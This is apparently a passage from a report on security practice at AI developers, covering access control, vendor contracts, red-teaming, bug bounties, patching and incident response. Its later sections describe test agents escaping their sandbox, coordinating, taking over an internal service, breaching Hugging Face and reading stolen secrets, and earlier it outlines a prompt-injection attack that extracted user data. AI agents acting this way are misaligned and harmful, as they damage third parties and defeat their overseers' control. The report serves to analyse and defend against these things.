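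Researchers also do better work when they can read each other's code and discuss half-finished ideas. People who know the company records every file they open may stop looking at projects outside their own, and some will avoid reporting a security problem if doing so would reveal that they looked where they shouldn't have. Anthropic's agreement with METR, a non-profit investigating the testing incidents, allows employees to share confidential information with the investigators. Developers could give similar written protection to staff who take a concern to the board or a regulator, and bar the insider-risk team from searching for evidence that staff have contacted either one.

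Reducing access interferes less with this culture than watching everyone does. Anthropic says its spring effort cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. Standing access stays on even when nobody is using it. If 60 engineers have it all year, their accounts have a total of 525,600 hours of access. If each engineer needs only 20 hours and requests them when necessary, the total falls to 1,200. A patient thief can still wait for an approved session or request access himself, so a second person should approve each request. Everyone else can still read ordinary research code without asking.

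### A checklist for one vendor

Suppose the developer of the shipping-document model hires a labelling firm whose 12 reviewers correct the model's mistakes. They work through 40,000 scanned pages a month, or about 160 pages each per working day.

| Item | What the contract requires | How the developer checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Data held | One month's pages at most, without customers' names or prices | Compares the firm's file list with its own every quarter |
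| Credentials issued | 12 named accounts with passkeys, which open only the review tool | Compares the accounts with the firm's staff list every month |
| Expiry | Accounts close after 30 days unless a named manager renews them | Tries to sign in with an expired account |
| Logging | The developer records every page that a reviewer opens | Investigates anyone who opens more than 400 pages in a day |
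| Breach notice | A call within 24 hours of a suspected breach and a list of affected pages within 72 | Phones the firm's emergency number one weekend |
| End of access | All accounts, keys and copies gone within a day | Runs the test described below |

The monthly deletion matters most because without it, the firm would hold 480,000 pages after a year, and a thief could take them all. The contract should also require the firm to name any supplier that handles the pages and to hold that supplier to the same terms.

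In the first month, while the firm still has a reason to cooperate, the developer tests whether it can cut off the firm's access. An engineer signs in to a spare account with a reviewer's permissions, leaves the page open and asks IT to close the account at noon. Once the account is closed, she tries the password, the open page, the key that the firm's software uses, and an old link to a shared folder. The password, key and link fail immediately, but the open page keeps showing new documents until nine that evening because the review tool checks permission only at sign-in. The developer changes the tool to check every request and repeats the test the following week.

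No such test can show that the firm has deleted its own copies. The developer can ask for a signed statement but can't verify it, so it has good reason to send only the pages the reviewers need.

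## Finding and fixing flaws

The flaw in the review tool was easy to find once somebody thought of leaving a page open. But an AI developer may run hundreds of services, and no engineer will think of everything that could be wrong with them. The company needs several ways to look for flaws, since each will miss some that another would catch. It also needs enough people to fix the flaws it finds, which is becoming harder than finding them.

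### Five ways to look

In a design review, a security engineer reads the plan for a feature before anyone writes the code. Once the system is built, internal red teams and outside testers attack it, and a bug bounty rewards anyone else who reports a flaw. AI tools search the source code for flaws, and the better ones also write a small program to prove that a suspected flaw is real.

The costs below are rough estimates for a company with a few hundred staff.

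| Method | Good at finding | Tends to miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design review | Wrong assumptions about who may do what | Mistakes that programmers make later | Half a day per feature |
| Internal red team | Small flaws that add up across several teams' systems | Oddities that the company has stopped noticing | Two or more salaries |
| Outside testers | Those same oddities | Anything the contract excludes or that takes months to understand | $50,000 for two people for three weeks |
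| Bug bounty | Surprising flaws in public products | Internal systems and anything the rules exclude | The rewards, plus about an hour to check each report |
| AI code search | Familiar mistakes across millions of lines | Settings and arrangements that aren't in the code | Computing, plus the time to check and fix the results |

Design review is the least expensive of these methods and the easiest to skip. A reviewer might have caught OpenAI's sign-in flaw at the design stage by asking what else a forum login could open. An AI tool can read far more than any reviewer, but only what somebody gives it. For example, the open internet connection that let model tests reach real companies was a fault in Irregular's test environment, so a search of Anthropic's own code would not have revealed it.

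The 250-person developer from the earlier examples could review the design of anything that affects sign-in or the model weights, use AI to search its code for flaws every week, and hire outside testers once a year. It should open a public bug bounty only when someone has time to read the reports.

### Microsoft's tests of 100 AI products

Microsoft, which formed its AI Red Team in 2018, has published the fullest account of red-teaming AI products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 operations up to October 2024. Its co-authors include Siva Kumar, who led the 2020 interviews on securing machine learning.

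The team starts from the harm an attacker could cause and works backwards to how they could cause it, so testers don't spend time on clever tricks that would achieve nothing. Academic attacks on models often use gradients, calculations that show how to change an input to get a chosen output. These attacks take a lot of computation and usually require full access to the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that hand-written prompts often worked just as well, especially as one step in an attack on the whole product. In one operation, testers used prompts in a less common language to learn the names of internal functions. They then planted instructions that made the model write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data.

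One of Microsoft's five case studies concerned a flaw in conventional software rather than in a model. A service that processed video with generative AI relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a free program for converting video. A malicious video file could make the service send requests to addresses inside the company's network. This type of flaw, called server-side request forgery, also helped EchoLeak get data out of Copilot. The service's engineers updated FFmpeg and moved it into an isolated environment with no network access. Eighteen months after Microsoft published this case, Hacktron's researchers got into OpenAI's forum through an outdated image decoder, and Discourse made the same two repairs.

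The case is a useful warning, but it can't show how often an old component is the weak point. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't count their findings by cause, and their other four case studies concern harmful content, scams, bias and users in distress. The team concentrated on application security in 2021, then spent a growing share of its time on harmful output. A developer that copies this programme should decide in advance how much testing to devote to ordinary security, or the more novel work may displace it.

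Microsoft's red team only finds problems, and product teams fix them. This leaves the red team free to criticise, but a finding can sit in a product team's queue behind new features. Each fix needs a deadline and a named owner, and the red team should repeat the attack afterwards.

Critics had already questioned what developers mean when they say they have red-teamed a product. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, argued that treating the practice as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) adds that testing should cover the whole system throughout its development, as well as the finished model. A developer's report should therefore state which parts of the product the testers attacked, what access they started with, how long they had, and which findings remain open.

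Testing has also become more continuous. OpenAI hired the security firm SpecterOps for continuous red-teaming in March 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, writes in *The Defender’s Window* (August 2026) that the company now uses its own models to look constantly for ways into its systems, including wrong settings and accounts with too much access. This is a real improvement on a three-week test each year, which leaves 49 weeks in which a new setting can make its findings wrong. Microsoft's team had earlier automated much of its prompt testing with a free tool called PyRIT, but insisted that people still have to decide which risks matter.

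### Paying strangers for bugs

OpenAI opened its bounty in April 2023 on Bugcrowd, a platform that runs such programmes for many companies. In The Record's *ChatGPT’s maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs*, Bugcrowd's founder, Casey Ellis, called the first response "noisy" because it attracted many people who might not otherwise have joined a bounty. By March 2025, OpenAI had rewarded 209 reports, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025). If each had earned $6,500, the programme would have cost about $680,000 a year, slightly more than two engineers at the $300,000 assumed earlier. Reading the reports is probably a bigger burden for most companies than paying for them.

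OpenAI's maximum bug bounty reward started at $20,000, rose to $100,000 in March 2025 and reached $172,000, including bonuses, in November 2026. Few researchers will ever earn that much, so the ordinary rewards matter more. In 2024, OpenAI's Bugcrowd page listed standard rewards of $200 to $6,500. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that the November change more than quadrupled, on average, the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws. A critical flaw in ChatGPT, Codex or the service that developers build on can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000.

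OpenAI also pays more for well-written reports. The extra money is worth paying if a working demonstration saves an engineer several hours of guessing. A demonstration might have helped Adam Uzonyi, the ChatGPT user who reported receiving other people's details. OpenAI had to reopen his report before accepting it at the highest priority, and *URGENT* records a reward of $2,000.

#### A separate bounty for misbehaving agents

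In March 2026 OpenAI added a safety bounty for problems that might not count as security vulnerabilities, including hidden instructions that hijack a user's agent, agents that take forbidden actions on OpenAI's website at scale, and answers that reveal proprietary information about how its models reason (OpenAI, 2026). The top reward at launch was $7,500 (Quinn, *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*). The public programme excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), but OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns on them.

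Under OpenAI's rule, an attack that hijacks an agent qualifies only if it works at least half the time. This spares staff from investigating one-off results, but the threshold is too high. An attack that works 10% of the time, sent to 1,000 users, would hijack about 100 agents. Checking reports of less reliable attacks isn't difficult either. If an attack succeeds 5% of the time, running it 59 times gives a 95% chance of at least one success. A better rule would consider the damage as well as the success rate, so that a 5% chance of sending out someone's mailbox counts as serious.

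#### Was $6,500 enough?

OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500 on 1 September, 38 days after the researchers reported how they had reached the company's internal code. That amount is the top of the 2024 standard range, so OpenAI may have treated the sign-in flaw as a serious but ordinary finding.

The access was worth far more than that. RAND's class 3 attackers, such as crime syndicates, may spend up to $1 million on one operation, and a rival or foreign intelligence service would want OpenAI's code at least as much. A bounty doesn't need to match what criminals would pay, because most researchers wouldn't sell to them and publishing a discovery brings researchers customers, but it should be worth their time. If each of the three researchers worked 30 hours between finding the flaw and reporting it, each earned about $72 an hour, well under the roughly $200 assumed for outside testers in the table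 above.

OpenAI's defence, in a comment that Jaiswal and colleagues published with their timeline, is that it had explicitly excluded the forum from scope and that the award covers only the flaw on its own side. The exclusion is reasonable because OpenAI can't give strangers permission to break into Discourse's servers. Paying generously for doing so anyway would encourage others to ignore the rules.

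However, the exclusion also made it harder to prove the flaw that was OpenAI's responsibility, because researchers had to take over the forum to show that controlling it gave access to employees' accounts. Researchers who obeyed the rules could only have described the danger, and a busy reader might have rated a hypothetical takeover quite low. A company can solve this by building a practice copy of each connected service and telling researchers to assume they already control it. Each copy would take an engineer a few days to build, and testing on it would harm nobody.

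The November increase came too late for Hacktron, because OpenAI agreed to top up rewards from the previous 30 days and Hacktron's was about two months old. But that month OpenAI also gave the firm testing work that covers the area where its researchers had got in, and a contract can settle permissions that a public bounty can't.

#### Other developers' rules

Other developers' bounties cover different kinds of flaws. In May 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that defeats a model's safeguards on many different questions. Google opened a dedicated AI bounty in October 2025 that offered up to $30,000 but excluded jailbreaks. Microsoft has offered up to $30,000 for flaws in Copilot.

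In December 2025, Microsoft began to pay researchers for critical flaws that affect its online services, even if the faulty code belongs to another company or an open-source project. Under a rule like that, a researcher who finds a flaw in an image decoder can get a reward from the company it endangers. Such a rule is closer to how attackers choose their targets, since they don't care who wrote the code.

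A bounty can also attract too many reports. GitHub split its programme into a public and a private one in July 2026 after a flood of AI-generated reports, according to *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026). Curl, a free program that moves data to and from web addresses, ended its bounty in January 2026. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that fewer than 5% of the reports it received in 2025 were genuine, compared with more than 15% in earlier years.

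### Searching code with AI

Most of those bad reports came from people who submitted a model's answer without being able to tell whether it was right. The same technology gives much better results when someone makes the tool demonstrate the flaws it reports. A careful system has one agent look for suspicious code and another try to trigger the flaw in an isolated copy of the software. It then merges duplicates, ranks what remains and proposes a fix. A report with a working demonstration is rarely false, though the flaw may be trivial.

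Brockman used a publicly available OpenAI model to find and fix security flaws on his personal website. In about 15 minutes, it found 13 issues, including outdated code and a setting that let strangers forge email from his address. He thought many of them were probably not exploitable on their own. Fixing them took the model about an hour, four times as long as finding them, even though the site was small, with one owner and no customers to inconvenience.

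The gap is wider in larger efforts. In June 2026 OpenAI began Patch the Planet with the security firm Trail of Bits to find and fix flaws in open-source software. More than 30 projects had agreed to join, including curl and the programming languages Go and Python, according to ITPro's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program*. In the first 19 projects, engineers working with OpenAI's models had found hundreds of security issues, and the projects had accepted dozens of patches, as ChatAI's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Push With New Patch the Planet Initiative* reports. These numbers suggest that many issues were still unfixed, though they don't give an exact rate because one patch can fix several issues and some findings were still confidential.

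The effort had a clear success with PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of websites. The security company Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw, and Wiz independently found and reported the same flaw and a second one. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes two months of work by maintainers, researchers and security companies to prepare fixes and protections before publication. It is worrying that two companies found the same flaw, because a hostile team could also have found it during those two months.

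OpenAI also uses these tools on itself, in a system for finding, checking and fixing flaws that it calls the Defense Factory. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* reports that more than 250 people took part in a recent sprint, although the company's latest models did much of the searching. That is as many people as the smaller developer in the earlier examples has in total. Outsiders can't work out the cost per flaw without knowing how long each person spent, but a company with some of the world's best cyber models evidently still needed many people.

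These accounts come mainly from a company that sells the models involved, and figures on false alarms are harder to find than counts of flaws. Stenberg's rate of under 5% describes reports from strangers hoping for a reward, so it doesn't measure the tools themselves. A fair comparison would give the same code to several tools and have the maintainers judge every result and record how long each took to check. Buyers can run a small version of this test on a month of their own code.

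### A queue of 200 reports a week

Suppose a large developer receives 200 reports a week from its bug bounty program, testers and AI tools, and 30% are real. Each report takes one hour to check, and each real flaw takes six hours to fix. Checking the reports takes 200 hours a week and fixing the 60 real flaws takes 360, or 560 hours in total. If an employee is available for an average of 32 hours a week, the developer needs 17.5 people to do this work.

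The company would save more time by halving the time needed for each fix than by halving the number of false reports. Faster fixes would save 180 hours a week, or between five and six people, while a filter that cut false reports from 140 to 70 would save 70 hours, or about two people. Even a perfect filter would leave 60 real flaws, which take 420 hours a week to check and fix.

The shortage also doesn't show up straight away. With 15 people instead of 17.5, the team has 480 hours a week. It can check everything and fix about 47 flaws a week, which leaves 13 unfixed. After half a year, it has a list of roughly 350 confirmed but unfixed flaws, which anyone who steals it could use to break into the company.

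The balance between checking and fixing depends on how many reports are real. At Stenberg's 5%, ten of the 200 would be real, and the team would spend 200 hours checking reports and 60 fixing flaws. The two tasks take equal time when one report in six is real. Volunteers who maintain free software and accept reports from anyone may well see a lower share than that, which would explain why they complain about bad reports. A developer with tools that prove their findings sees a higher share, so fixing limits how fast that developer can become safer.

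Brockman seems to accept this reasoning. He calls it an "anti-goal" for OpenAI to produce more findings that people have to check, and he wants a shorter path from discovery to a safe fix. He suggests that an agent write a narrow patch and a test to catch the same mistake in future, then confirm that the original attack no longer works. People would still review consequential changes. If this cut the average fix from six hours to two, the queue above would take 320 hours of work a week, or ten people.

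#### Which flaws come first

Most companies can't fix every flaw at once. By mid-November 2026, VulnCheck, which tracks vulnerabilities, had counted 100,000 publicly listed that year and knew of attackers using 1,363 of them, about 1.4%, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). A company should therefore first patch the flaws that attackers are known to use, then those that strangers can reach from the internet.

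The 1.4% is a starting point, since it covers only attacks that somebody has noticed. It also excludes flaws in a developer's own products, which rarely get a public identifier. The team has to consider what an attacker would gain from each of those. A flaw that exposes the weights to any researcher's account may deserve attention before one that lets a stranger deface the careers page.

A flaw can remain after an engineer closes the ticket. OpenAI's *Defense Factory* cautions, in a note to its chart of urgent findings, that a completed entry is not proof of a fix independently verified in the live system. The person who reported the flaw, or the tool that found it, should run the original attack against the live product. Someone should then search for the same mistake elsewhere, which might have prevented some of the later attacks on Microsoft's Copilot.

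### When a patch breaks something

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency, and many people suspected an attack. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report by Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), says that AI tools are finding more flaws and that organisations' rush to patch them can also cause glitches.

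The volume of patches has grown. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November, nearly 20 times as many as in the same month of 2025, according to figures from the security firm Qualys reported in The Straits Times. Yuval Itzchakov of A Security told the newspaper that emergency patches now go into core systems within hours, "often without the full testing cycle".

It is much less clear whether hurried patches caused these outages. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that the director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to patching. Microsoft partly blamed its outage on a failed server upgrade, which isn't necessarily a security patch. The government found no sign that the outages were connected. The experts who blame patching have a plausible mechanism and one confirmed case, which is enough reason to prepare for the problem but not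 to assume that it caused all of the week's outages.

A company can decide how fast to patch by comparing the risk that an untested patch causes an outage with the risk of an intrusion during testing. Suppose a patch released without full testing has a 2% chance of causing an outage that costs $1 million. Skipping the full tests then costs $20,000 on average. Full testing would remove that risk but take three days. If anyone on the internet can reach the flaw, and there is a 1% chance each day of an intrusion that costs $10 million, waiting three days costs about $300,000 on average, so the company should patch immediately. If only someone already inside the network could use the flaw, and the daily chance is 0.01%, waiting costs about $3,000, so the company should finish its tests.

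It can also reduce both risks at once. Engineers can switch off the vulnerable feature for a few days while they test the patch. Or they can install the patch on 1% of the servers, watch for an hour, then extend it to 10% and finally to the rest, with the old version ready to restore. This works well for model servers, which are numerous and nearly identical, but badly for a system that exists only once, such as the company's sign-in server. The team should therefore build a second copy of that server before it needs to patch it urgently.

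### Code written by AI

AI now writes most of the code at the leading developers, so the flaws these companies fix next year will depend partly on how securely their models write code. In the best-known early measurement, *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce and colleagues had GitHub Copilot complete programs in 89 situations where a security mistake was likely. About 40% of the resulting programs contained a vulnerability. Models have improved greatly since then, so the figure is a poor guide to the code they write today.

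AI can lower the rate of flaws in code and still increase the total number. If it helps a company write five times as much code with half as many mistakes per line, the company ends up with two and a half times as many mistakes. People also read each line less carefully when there is so much code to read.

Brockman says OpenAI has started to train models specifically to write secure code, aiming to eliminate some classes of vulnerability from new software. Its coding agent, Codex, also checks changes before they go live. Both measures are sensible, but a model may approve its own mistakes, just as writers miss their own typos. A second model from another developer would probably catch more, and a person should still read any change to permissions, sign-in or the handling of secret keys. Blocking unsafe code automatically helps even more. For example, a build system can reject any new code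 that unpickles network messages, whether a person or a model wrote it.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

Formal verification can show that a program follows a rule on every permitted input, whereas testing covers only the inputs somebody tried. An engineer writes an exact statement of the rule, which says what the program must or must never do, and a proof that the program follows it. A computer can check this proof step by step. If the check succeeds, no permitted input, even one chosen by an attacker, can make the program break the rule.

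Until recently, formal verification was too slow for ordinary software. The proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it found in them. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) gives an example from a library for RISC-V, a family of computer chips. Single-threaded test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

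The proof in this example applies only to test programs that do one thing at a time, to one kind of error, and to inputs below a limit. Software that runs several tasks at once could still fail in ways the proof doesn't cover. Even a proof this narrow can eliminate the sort of mistake that causes the most trouble. The image decoder on OpenAI's forum had a memory error that let the researchers in, and a decoder with a suitable proof would not have had that error.

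They could still have used the sign-in flaw if they had taken over the forum by other means, because the sign-in system worked as its engineers had designed it. A proof would have helped only if somebody had first written down the right rule, such as "a login made for the forum must never open a ChatGPT account". Models can increasingly write the proof and can help draft the rule, but a person who understands the company's systems still has to decide whether it is the rule the company needs.

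## Detecting intrusions and deciding when to stop work

Somebody will eventually break into a company's systems, however carefully the company writes its rules and fixes its flaws. Incident response is the work of noticing an intrusion, stopping it and dealing with the consequences. Much of it is technical, but there can also be long delays when people who have seen part of the problem don't know whom to tell or whether they are allowed to act.

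### Seven steps and their decisions

| Step | Decision |
|---|---|
| Alert | Which events wake somebody, and which can wait until morning? |
| Triage | Is it real, and could it be worse than it looks? |
| Escalation | Who has to know, and who takes charge? |
| Containment | What should the company disconnect or stop, and at what cost? |
| Evidence | What must staff copy before they delete or rebuild anything? |
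| Notice | Whom should the company tell before it has all the facts? |
| Review | What has to change, and may the work restart? |

The steps overlap. A responder who sees a stranger using a researcher's account may close the account before she knows what the stranger took, then start triage again when she sees the same activity on a second account.

Containing an intrusion often conflicts with preserving evidence of it. Wiping a server removes the intruder but also the record of which keys the intruder copied, so the company has to replace every key or guess. It is usually better to disconnect the server and copy its disk and memory before wiping it. Notifying people is difficult because they want to hear quickly, when the facts are least certain. EU privacy law generally gives a company 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to tell the regulator, and lets it send details later.

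Triage is harder for AI developers because their own experiments scan networks and attack practice machines. A responder who traces an alert to an experiment still has to check whether the experiment is doing something its owners didn't permit. She may skip this check and close the alert because she has already found the cause.

### Three warnings at OpenAI

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill reached the internet and parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies have published detailed timelines showing what the defenders knew and when.

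The first warning came in late May, when, according to OpenAI, an internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission and exchanging messages with agents that were supposed to work alone. The leaders who ran the security response in July did not know about this. It isn't clear whether the team told anyone in security, or whether it could have stopped the work itself. A rule requiring staff to report such observations to the security team, even when they seem to be only odd model behaviour, would have helped.

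On 26 June, agents in an evaluation called ExploitGym gained administrator access to an internal software service. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which ones answer. Responders traced the sweep to the evaluation and found that agents were using the service to pass messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that nobody needed to stop the evaluation. OpenAI doesn't explain this advice or say who made the final decision.

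The agents' activity knocked the service out late on 4 July. The next day, responders found an unauthorised account and other signs of a complete takeover. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They opened the incident at 19:50 UTC and had a rebuilt service running by 01:16, less than five and a half hours later.

The responders worked quickly and competently, and this time they clearly had the authority to shut something down. However, the leaders in charge did not know about the message board or what it implied, although responders had found it eight days earlier. OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's maker on 6 July and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again by the early hours of 8 July.

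The restart was probably a worse mistake than the advice on 27 June. In June, responders had one odd alert and an apparent explanation. By 7 July, the company knew that its own models had taken over an internal service, and it had closed the route they used. Before approving a restart, somebody needed to review the May observation, the June alert and the July findings together, and ask why the models had looked for such a route and what else they had tried.

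### From Hugging Face's notice to the link

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an agent, apparently built on tools for security research, that took thousands of actions across many short-lived sandboxes. OpenAI had been running tests that fitted this description, and its own agents had taken over an internal service less than two weeks earlier. The connection is much easier to see in hindsight, but searching the records of recent tests for Hugging Face's name would have taken little effort. Any developer that tests its models' hacking skills should run such a search whenever another company reports an attack by an AI agent.

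The next alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, about 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco. It concerned unusual account activity in the research environment, which nobody had yet connected to Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 secrets from a company key store, including credentials for the monitoring tool that raised the alert.

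OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for pausing when in doubt would have stopped the evaluation by about 12:33, before the agents read the secrets at 14:43. The rule would also have helped on 27 June, because the responders had confirmed that the activity was real. But OpenAI has announced it for alerts from the systems that monitor its models' reasoning and actions, and both of these alerts came from a cybersecurity tool. The rule should also cover alerts from cybersecurity tools.

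On 20 July, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company, and OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked credentials from the set because its attacker had used them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI learned from this reply that its own models were responsible, a week after the intrusion had ended.

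All three alerts, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, came on weekends, one of them during the Independence Day holiday. A company can't assume that its own experiments will cause trouble only during office hours.

### Hugging Face's weekend

The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted about 58 hours. The agents first obtained secrets from its servers early on Saturday 11 July, and their last recorded action was at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut their network access. About two-thirds of the roughly 17,600 actions that investigators reconstructed took place on that Saturday and Sunday, according to the daily totals in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

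In its first notice, Hugging Face credited the detection to a system in which a language model sorts security signals from everyday noise. The combination of several signals revealed the intrusion. The company was more self-critical in its later technical report. According to noze, several tools had raised signals during the attack, but nothing connected them or raised the alert to the right severity. Both accounts can be true if the signals were connected late. Hugging Face's remedy suggests that they were, since a serious signal now pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

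To contain the intrusion, the company closed the flaws the agents had used to get in, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials. It also recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside machine they had used as a base, according to the technical report quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Those logs made it possible to reconstruct most of what had happened. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets connected with the tests they were trying to solve.

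#### Why commercial models refused to help

Investigators can't read 17,000 log entries quickly, so Hugging Face gave the job to AI agents, which did in hours what would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

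Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines to analyze the logs. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. The agents had encoded much of their traffic, so a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. A company that relied on that search would not have known to replace the other three-quarters.

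The safeguards are strict for a good reason. If a model helped everyone who claimed to be investigating an intrusion, attackers would make the same claim. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on commercial models. It would be better for providers to verify defenders in advance than to loosen the safeguards. OpenAI has a programme for this, but it admitted Hugging Face only after the incident. A security team should apply to such a programme before it needs one, keep an open-weight model ready as a backup, and test both on the logs of an old incident. An AI developer can switch off the safeguards on its own model, but it should use a different model if it suspects its own.

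### What OpenAI changed

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each type of work separately before letting it resume. It took the software service that the agents had misused out of their environment. Risky work must now run in virtual machines behind two independent sets of network limits, so that breaking one should not be enough to reach the internet.

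The company is also extending its automated testing to these barriers and adding tripwires, decoys that raise an alert when anyone touches them.

OpenAI's new response process brings safety, security and alignment incidents under one plan, with written triggers for escalation. This addresses a confusion that OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, where it says it at first saw the case mainly as a security issue. How an incident is classified affects who joins the response. A security engineer will look for the flaw that let the agents through, while an alignment researcher is more likely to ask why the agents kept trying and whether they will look for another flaw.

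OpenAI is also developing a way to find and halt every evaluation of a given type across the company, which it needed in July. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the family of models mainly responsible was shut down, but on 29 July, ten days after the alert, they found another version still running.

#### Would better monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, since earlier versions of these monitors existed but did not run on these evaluations. But OpenAI improved the monitors using what it had learned from this incident, so testing them on the same events overstates how well they work. A page also helps only if somebody acts on it, and on 27 June OpenAI received an alert but let the evaluation continue.

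The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing that the monitored models use. A company that spends $10 million a month on computing for those models would spend another $2 million a month to monitor them. Developers with weaker models could reasonably monitor only the runs that have access to tools or secrets.

#### The pauses in training

In late July, OpenAI began a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause as the first time the company had paused any development over safety concerns. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident specifically. The company was also concerned that the Astra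 model might be rated "Critical", although Astra was not involved in the incident.

The second pause, in September, may mean that the first repairs were inadequate. It may also mean that the company had become more willing to stop work, which would be an improvement on 27 June. Both may be true, and the number of pauses alone can't show which matters more.

### Were the failures basic?

Critics argue that ordinary mistakes explain much of the damage. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, judges that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate and failed to alert the researchers running the tests. noze makes a similar point about Hugging Face, where a configuration error had given a shared account administrator rights over several clusters. At OpenAI, many research jobs similarly shared one credential for the internal software service. Both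 arrangements violated the principle of least privilege, one of the oldest rules in security.

OpenAI replies that its controls balanced security and usefulness "based on OpenAI's understanding of the threat at the time". It had tested the sandbox, but the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws. The agents also cooperated, which the company had not planned for.

This is a fair defence of some of the design. No company can patch an unknown flaw, and few had planned for hundreds of agents sharing discoveries. But the test was meant to measure how well models could break into systems, so attempts on the test environment itself were foreseeable. Developers also knew by April, when Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, that models were becoming dangerous in this way.

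The defence doesn't justify OpenAI's response. By 27 June its staff had evidence that the company's understanding of the threat was out of date, and by 5 July they had much more. OpenAI lacked basic measures: a way to bring warnings together, a named person with the power to stop the test, and conditions for restarting it. OpenAI partly accepts this. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in a blog post the same day that they "should have".

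Outsiders have little independent evidence about those decisions. At OpenAI's request, METR and the research group Redwood Research examined how the agents behaved between 7 and 13 July. Their review is detailed, but that period excludes the advice of 27 June, the first response on 5 July and the delay on 19 July.

The case also shows why fixing basic weaknesses has become more urgent. Hugging Face concludes that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*). Most of the agents' attempts failed, but the agents could try again faster than people could read the logs. A human intruder might have missed an over-privileged account for months, but agents are now likely to find it over a weekend.

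### Telling the public, in 2023 and 2026

OpenAI (2026) publicly disclosed its role on 21 July, the day after it made the link. By contrast, it did not publicly disclose a breach in early 2023, when an intruder got into its internal messaging systems and copied details from a forum where employees discussed the company's technology. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023 but did not tell the FBI. The public learned of the breach from The New York Times in July 2024, about 15 months later.

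According to the newspaper, the executives reasoned that the intruder had not taken information about customers or partners and was probably a private individual with no link to a foreign government. Whether such information was taken is a common test for giving notice of a breach, and it treats customers fairly. But it doesn't cover the algorithmic insights that RAND considers worth protecting from states, so a company could lose its most valuable research without having to disclose the loss. Publishing the stolen details would have made things worse, but OpenAI could have announced the breach without them.

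The change from 15 months to one day is weak evidence of progress because the cases aren't equivalent. In 2026 the victim was another company, which had already published its own notice and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. The victim had contacted the FBI by then, according to the Reuters report summarised in Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*. OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent. A better test of its openness would be another breach known only to its own staff, but outsiders can't observe how it handles those.

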